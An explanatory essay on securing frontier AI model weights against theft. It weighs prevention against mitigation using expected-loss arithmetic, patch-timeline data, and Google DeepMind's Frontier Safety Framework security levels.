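On 2 December the NSA told organisations to speed up the change immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tangermann's (2026) headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, goes further than the agency statement he quotes. He also reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publicly supported the agency's advice. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind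 digital security, with help from unreleased models. Davis reports in *Keep Calm and Upgrade the Encryption* that the companies told the US government but have not said publicly what the weaknesses are or how practical an attack would be.

These discoveries are separate from four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, explains that the papers describe a theoretical attack by quantum computers on the foundations of two major post-quantum standards, but that the attack does not threaten current systems. The companies still recommend the new standards. Experts quoted in *'Don't panic': Cryptography experts urge action, not alarm, over AI warnings* (The Straits Times, 2026) also advised firms to upgrade faster but not to panic.

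In this case, society learned of a danger early through an unreleased model, which is what an adaptation buffer requires. But someone who had stolen a copy of one of these models could have looked for the same weaknesses without telling anyone. Even a quick change of encryption would not protect messages that a spy agency had already recorded, since the agency could decrypt them later.

AI companies have a further reason to hurry, because weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption or digital signatures would make their model weights easier to steal. They use encryption to protect weights in transit, and digital signatures to confirm that only approved code can read them.

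### Which harms can preparation reduce?

**Cyberattacks** are the most promising case, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy and defenders can search for flaws with the same models as attackers. But patches take a long time to reach the computers that need them:

time needed = time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 107 days to install a patch for a flaw that attackers are not known to be using, and 87 days for one that they are. If defenders find a flaw on the first day, half of the affected organisations would be safe after about four months (14 + 107 days). That is just within the usual lag of open-weight models, but the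 other half would still be exposed. The installation figures come from data collected by February 2026, so organisations may have become faster or slower since.

Attackers can move much faster. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Rapid7 that found attackers exploited serious flaws within three days on average. A published patch can even help them, because it shows where the flaw was. Old flaws also accumulate. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, in data on 1,293 firms, 86 to 97 per cent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. The hospitals that WannaCry disrupted in 2017 had also left a known flaw unpatched.

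Organisations therefore need defences that work even when a patch arrives late. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings, and keeping detailed logs. Backups help after an attack that destroys or locks files, but they don't stop a spy agency from reading them.

**Biological attacks** are harder to prepare for quickly. Toner's suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert in the field and that this is only a sketch. Governments could extend screening or buy masks within months, but vaccines take much longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. That was a record, and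 vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Researchers have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades.

Society cannot develop this kind of protection from scratch in six or eight months, so preparation has to start before the model exists. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to that point. Starting early is easier to justify because measures that work against natural outbreaks are worth having even if nobody ever steals a model.

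**A rival's gain in AI research** is a harm that software patches and vaccines can't prevent. If a state steals a model and uses it to build better ones, the victim loses part of its lead, whether or not the thief attacks anyone. Toner says her argument does not apply to competition at the frontier. For that, she is more hopeful about export controls, which can limit how many actors can build the largest computing clusters.

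Adaptation could still reduce some of the damage later if the rival used its improved models for hacking. But those models might be better than the defenders' own, and then the defenders could no longer count on finding the same flaws first. Toner herself is not confident that adaptation would cope with very fast progress, especially if several new dangers arrived within a few years. A buffer can also disappear suddenly if someone discovers a technique that makes models that are already public much better at hacking.

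### How security buys time for adaptation

The earlier example can illustrate how much time security can add. In it, open-weight developers match a model three months after its release, and a thief needs two months to put a stolen copy to use. Suppose the company gives defenders access five months before release.

| When the theft happens | Time before the first attacker can use the model's abilities |
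|---|---|
| On the day defenders get access | 2 months |
| On the day of release | 7 months |
| Never | 8 months |

In the first case, most organisations would still be exposed to a flaw that defenders had found on the first day, because the typical organisation needs about four months to be safe. In the second, more than half would have installed the patch. Security that delays a theft by five months is therefore nearly as useful for this purpose as security that prevents it. Judging security only by whether a state will eventually succeed undervalues imperfect security.

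Delaying a theft helps little if nobody uses the time to prepare. A company that secures a model but tells no one what it can do delays the thief without helping the thief's future victims. But giving defenders access conflicts with the strictest security. About 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, whereas the network in the SL5 draft has no outside connections.

One possible compromise is for the company to run the model itself and send software maintainers only reports, as Anthropic does when it scans open-source software. This could work on an isolated network if staff brought the code in and sent the reports out. At the limit of 8 kilobits per second calculated earlier, they could send ten-page reports on all 5,087 flaws in less than two days. The arrangement would suit open-source code better than private code, because a bank or a rival technology company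 may not want to hand its code over.

Defenders would also lose the freedom to use the model to investigate their own systems. Some of that work requires fewer safeguards than ordinary customers have. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks, its safeguards blocked all of them for ordinary customers and 46 for customers approved for defensive work, but none for those approved to carry out authorised attacks on systems. A company could isolate its newest model and offer approved defenders the previous one, but they would then be preparing for a slightly weaker attacker than a thief with the newest model.

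One company's security also can't give society more time to prepare if a thief can get the same ability from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found weaknesses in current cryptography, so a thief could have stolen the ability to find them from either company.

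## How should effort be divided between prevention and mitigation?

Prevention and mitigation compete for the same money, staff and political attention. Each one's share should depend on how far it can reduce the danger and whether anyone will adopt it. Nobody can measure either factor well, but simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most.

### The chance of theft and its harm

The expected loss from theft is the chance that it happens multiplied by the harm it would do:

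expected loss = p × L

Prevention lowers p, the chance of theft, and mitigation lowers L, the harm. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew the same distinction in a 1972 paper on insurance, calling measures that make a loss less likely "self-protection" and measures that make it smaller "self-insurance". For example, safer wiring makes a warehouse fire less likely, while sprinklers make it less destructive.

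Suppose the probability of theft is 0.6 and a theft would do 100 units of harm. Suppose also that strict security would cut the probability to 0.1, and that mitigation would cut the harm by 20 per cent.

| Measures in place | p | L | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Mitigation only | 0.6 | 80 | 48 |
| Strict security only | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 0.1 | 80 | 8 |

Each strategy is worth less the better the other works. Mitigation saves 12 units by itself, but only 2 if the company already has strict security. Strict security saves 50 units by itself and 40 if mitigation is already in place.

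Mitigation keeps most of its value while strict security remains uncertain. If the company has a 30 per cent chance of having strict security when the attack comes, mitigation saves 9 units on average (0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2).

A company that can divide its budget finely should spend each extra dollar on whichever of p or L it would cut by the larger percentage. If another $10 million could lower either p from 0.50 to 0.45 (10 per cent) or L from 100 to 85 (15 per cent), the money should go to mitigation. The answer would be the same if a theft were ten times as harmful. Greater harm is a reason to spend more in total, but it does not by itself favour prevention.

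Sometimes one strategy makes the other more effective. For example, a tight limit on outbound data makes a response plan more valuable because it slows a theft, giving the company a better chance of noticing it in time.

L is also an average of very different outcomes. Suppose nine thefts in ten would each do 10 units of harm and the tenth would do 1,000, for an average of 109. Halving the harm of the ordinary thefts would lower the average by only 4 per cent, while halving the harm of the catastrophic one would lower it by 46 per cent. The best form of mitigation can therefore be a measure that reduces harm only from the worst thefts.

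### How much a company should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend on protecting information. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds against the company's existing defences, and S(z) the chance after it spends a further z dollars. D is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The net benefit of the spending is:

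net benefit = (v − S(z)) × D − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that:

- each extra dollar improves security by less than the one before, and no amount makes it perfect;
- spending can make an attack less likely to succeed, but cannot change how likely someone is to attack;
- the company cares only about its average loss, so it would not pay extra to avoid a disaster;
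- additional security has no fixed costs.

For two broad families of the function S, they found that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss. One family has this form, where α measures how much security a dollar buys:

S(z) = v ÷ (αz + 1)

Suppose an attack would certainly succeed without further spending, D is $400 million, and spending $100 million would halve the attack's chance of success. The company should then spend $100 million, or 25 per cent of its expected loss.

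With the other family, a company should concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. In Gordon and Loeb's example, extra security is worth buying only if vulnerability (v) is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves. The sceptic makes a similar case against SL5, arguing that a leading state would probably succeed whatever the company spent. But with the first family, the best amount to spend keeps rising with vulnerability. We therefore can't use the model to settle the dispute without knowing how quickly security spending reduces a state's chances, and RAND's experts disagreed about that.

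The 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to protecting frontier models. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article on the model, notes that mathematicians have extended the rule to many other functions but that it fails for some. Gordon and Loeb also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses. SL5 has large fixed costs, because a company has to pay for secure buildings and new chips before it gets the full protection. In the model, fixed costs raise the total a company should spend, but if they are high enough, the company should spend nothing. The assumption about attackers is also doubtful, because a state can choose to steal from whichever company has the weakest defences.

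The model also includes only the company's own losses. If a theft in the example would cost other people a further $1.2 billion, D would be $1.6 billion for society as a whole, and the best amount to spend would be $300 million. If the company spent only $100 million, the total cost to society, including spending and expected loss, would be $900 million instead of $700 million.

*AI Security Priorities* recommends public investment in security measures that a company cannot justify commercially. It ranks priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, and the order depends heavily on cost. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states ranked first for importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth. Plans for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness, and none of the top six on that list was a hardware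 project. Sharing information about threats and incidents was in the top six of both lists. Specifications for testing a company's defences with simulated attacks ranked second for cost-effectiveness, but this ranking deserves some caution because the security company Irregular sells such tests and helped design the study.

### Adding the chance of adoption

A strategy achieves nothing if nobody adopts it. Suppose a campaigner has time to promote only one strategy, and the effort has a chance a of getting a company to adopt strict security, or a chance b of getting it to adopt mitigation. Promoting prevention does more good if:

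a × proportional cut in p > b × proportional cut in L

In the illustrative case, strict security cuts p from 0.6 to 0.1, which is a proportional cut of 83 per cent. Mitigation cuts L by 20 per cent, and b is 0.5. Prevention then wins if a is above 0.12:

a > (0.5 × 0.20) ÷ 0.83 = 0.12

On these numbers, the sceptic's argument holds only if the chance of persuading companies to adopt strict security is below about one in eight. That threshold is quite sensitive to the assumptions.

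| Change to the illustrative case | Prevention wins if a is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.12 |
| Companies are certain to adopt mitigation (b = 1) | 0.24 |
| Strict security cuts p only to 0.4 | 0.30 |
| Mitigation cuts L by 50 per cent | 0.30 |
| All three changes | Prevention cannot win |

Both a and b should count only adoption that would not have happened anyway. Most frontier developers already filter their training data to some extent, so a campaign for basic filtering might change little even though companies are willing to do it. The formula does not include the company's cost of strict security, but that cost affects the result by making the company more likely to refuse.

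A campaign for strict security can also succeed in part, since the sceptic expected companies to adopt a weaker substitute. Suppose the campaign has only a 5 per cent chance of full success but a 50 per cent chance of producing a substitute that lowers p from 0.6 to 0.5. On average it would cut expected loss by 12.5 per cent, more than the 10 per cent for the mitigation campaign, even though companies would almost always refuse the full demand. But if a company treats the substitute as equivalent to strict security, it may take risks it would otherwise have avoided, and those could cancel the benefit.

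### Criminals and states

The best strategy against one kind of thief may be a poor one against another. Suppose theft by a criminal group would do 10 units of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of happening, while theft by a state would do 100 units and has an 80 per cent chance. The table compares some possible campaigns, again with illustrative figures.

| Thief | Campaign | Chance of adoption | Effect if adopted | Average harm avoided |
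|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | SL3 security | 0.8 | p falls from 0.3 to 0.03 | 2.2 units |
| Criminal group | Mitigation | 0.5 | L falls by 30 per cent | 0.5 units |
| State | Strictest security | 0.05 | p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 2 units |
| State | Intermediate security | 0.3 | p falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 6 units |
| State | Mitigation | 0.5 | L falls by 10 per cent | 4 units |

Prevention is much better than mitigation against the criminal group, because SL3 is both effective and fairly easy to adopt. Prevention would be the better choice with any chance of adoption above 17 per cent. But the leading companies are already close to SL3, so much of this benefit may already exist.

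Both strategies work less well against the state. The table uses an assumed reduction in harm of only 10 per cent for mitigation, because a state can ignore takedown requests, already has chips, and mostly wants skills that a company cannot filter out. The strictest security would therefore need only a 10 per cent chance of adoption to match mitigation, but its chance in this case is 5 per cent. Intermediate security does best, although a state would still usually manage to steal the model. The strictest security would do better than intermediate security if the chance of adopting it rose above 15 per cent.

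Someone who thinks SL5 is unrealistic doesn't have to abandon prevention. Asking for something closer to SL4 may be better if companies are much more likely to agree to it and it would stop a reasonable share of theft attempts. If it would stop almost none, mitigation would be the better choice.

### How Google DeepMind makes the trade-off

AI companies already make judgements of this kind. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (3.1, April 2026) recommends a minimum level of security for each dangerous capability and explains why. The levels correspond to the goals of RAND's scale, but the framework does not require the specific measures RAND lists.

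| What the model can do | Recommended security | Reason for more security | Reason for less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with few or moderate resources to cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Some of these attacks are hard to defend against | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Greatly assist damaging cyberattacks | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
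| Systematically manipulate people in high-stakes situations | SL2+ | Misuse could do severe harm on a large scale | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially accelerate AI development | SL3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models | Much of the speed comes from the systems around the model |
| Fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly build far more capable models | None strong enough to outweigh the danger |

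SL2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures to SL2, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions of the framework recommended only SL2 for misuse, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a researcher at GovAI.

This reasoning resembles the expected-loss calculation. Who could steal the model affects p, and how well society can adapt affects L. Google DeepMind also weighs the harm to innovation, and accepts substantial harm only for the model that could automate AI research.

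Its argument about weapons depends on the thief and the user being the same. A terrorist group that could not break into Google might still obtain a copy that leaked from a state, and SL2+ isn't designed to stop states from stealing the model.

The argument about cyberattacks depends on defenders adapting quickly. If they do, a theft does less harm, which is in principle a sound reason to put less effort into prevention. But Google DeepMind refers only to the "potential" for automated defence and adaptation, and the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic has reported suggests that defenders adapt slowly.

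SL4 may still be too weak for a model that could automate AI research. Such a model would be an obvious target for a leading state's top-priority operation, which RAND's SL4 is not meant to stop. But SL5 does not exist yet, and Google DeepMind says that even SL4 would be effective only if the whole industry adopted it.

The framework makes the same point about all its recommended levels: better security at Google achieves less if a thief can take an equally capable model from a less careful company. Google DeepMind may therefore use less security than the framework recommends if it judges the lower level adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same protection. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, none has to improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve companies'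 policies, finds that several measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

The GovAI review supports the stronger security in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework but criticises its limited external accountability. The framework says the company may involve outside experts but does not specify when, or what information they would receive. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether the company has fairly weighed the chance of theft, the likely harm and the burden on innovation.

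### Side effects of each strategy

A company that plans for a theft may put less effort into preventing one. Economists call this moral hazard, as when someone with theft insurance stops locking the door. If mitigation cuts the harm from a theft by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent relative rise in the chance of theft cancels the benefit. That would mean a rise from 0.6 to 0.75 for a poorly defended company, but only from 0.1 to 0.125 for a well-defended one.

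Google DeepMind's argument about cyberattacks shows how expected mitigation can justify weaker security, which is reasonable if the mitigation really happens. Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance can even encourage people to take more care, if doing so lowers their premiums. Similarly, a government could offer help after a theft only to companies that had met a minimum standard of security beforehand.

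Some forms of mitigation also have drawbacks. Filtering training data can make a model less useful to honest scientists, and checks on cloud customers burden people who have done nothing wrong. Giving defenders early access to a model helps them prepare, but it also gives attackers more accounts and connections to target.

Strict security slows research, including research on making models safer. The SL5 draft's ban on interactive work with the weights would especially inconvenience safety researchers, because some of them study the weights. If safety work slows more than other research, the company could end up with a secure model that it understands less well.

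Securing models against theft may also increase secrecy. Outside testers, journalists and regulators learn less about a model if only a few vetted employees can use it, and a company can cite security to justify withholding embarrassing information. Internal oversight might not make up for this. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve companies' policies zero for the role of internal audit, although a company may do more in practice than its policy says. One remedy is to vet some independent inspectors and let them work inside the secure facilities, though this would add a small security risk.

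Strict security can also concentrate power. A company that keeps its best model on an isolated network can use it for its own research while everyone else works with weaker ones. The fixed costs of secure buildings and special chips favour the largest developers, and government vetting would give officials a say in who may work on the most capable AI. Theft can concentrate power too, particularly if the thief is a government that uses the model to watch its own citizens. Whether strict security increases or reduces the concentration of power depends partly on who controls the model and who can hold them to account.

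None of these side effects is included in p × L, and some could outweigh the difference between two strategies with similar results. They count more against the strictest security than against ordinary measures such as limiting outbound data, which most people outside the company would never notice.

### Delaying the model

A company that can't protect a model could also delay training it. There would be no weights to steal during the delay. Whether the delay helps afterwards depends on how the company uses the time.

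Suppose a model is valuable to thieves for eight months after training. With the company's current defences, the chance of theft is 8 per cent a month. Six months of security work would cut this to 2 per cent.

| Choice | Chance of theft during the eight months |
|---|---|
| Train now and improve security meanwhile | 42 per cent |
| Improve security for six months, then train | 15 per cent |

In this illustration, the delay reduces the risk by almost two-thirds but gives up six months of progress. If the company did no security work during the delay, it would only postpone the same risk. Anthropic made a short delay of this kind when it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks.

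Delaying only the release of a finished model is much less effective against theft. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. This makes misuse by customers less likely, but the weights already exist, so a thief could still take them. The thief would also gain more from stealing them because the public cannot use the model.

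Defenders can use a finished but unreleased model to find weaknesses. If the company delays training instead, they have to prepare with older models. This disadvantage may not matter much in the short term, because many software maintainers already know about more flaws than they can fix. At the recent rate of about three patches a day, a six-month delay would give them time to fix more than 500 of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

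The main objection to both delay and strict security is that they let competitors catch up. Delay by a single company is therefore most useful when that company has a clear lead. Companies with similar models would need to delay together.

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should commit in advance to pause development or deployment if they can't put sufficient controls in place. They found that most of the policies they reviewed used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions this important. Google DeepMind comes closer to a firm rule by requiring adequate security before it further develops or releases a model that has crossed one of its thresholds. But it decides for itself what is adequate, and may do so by comparison with its competitors.
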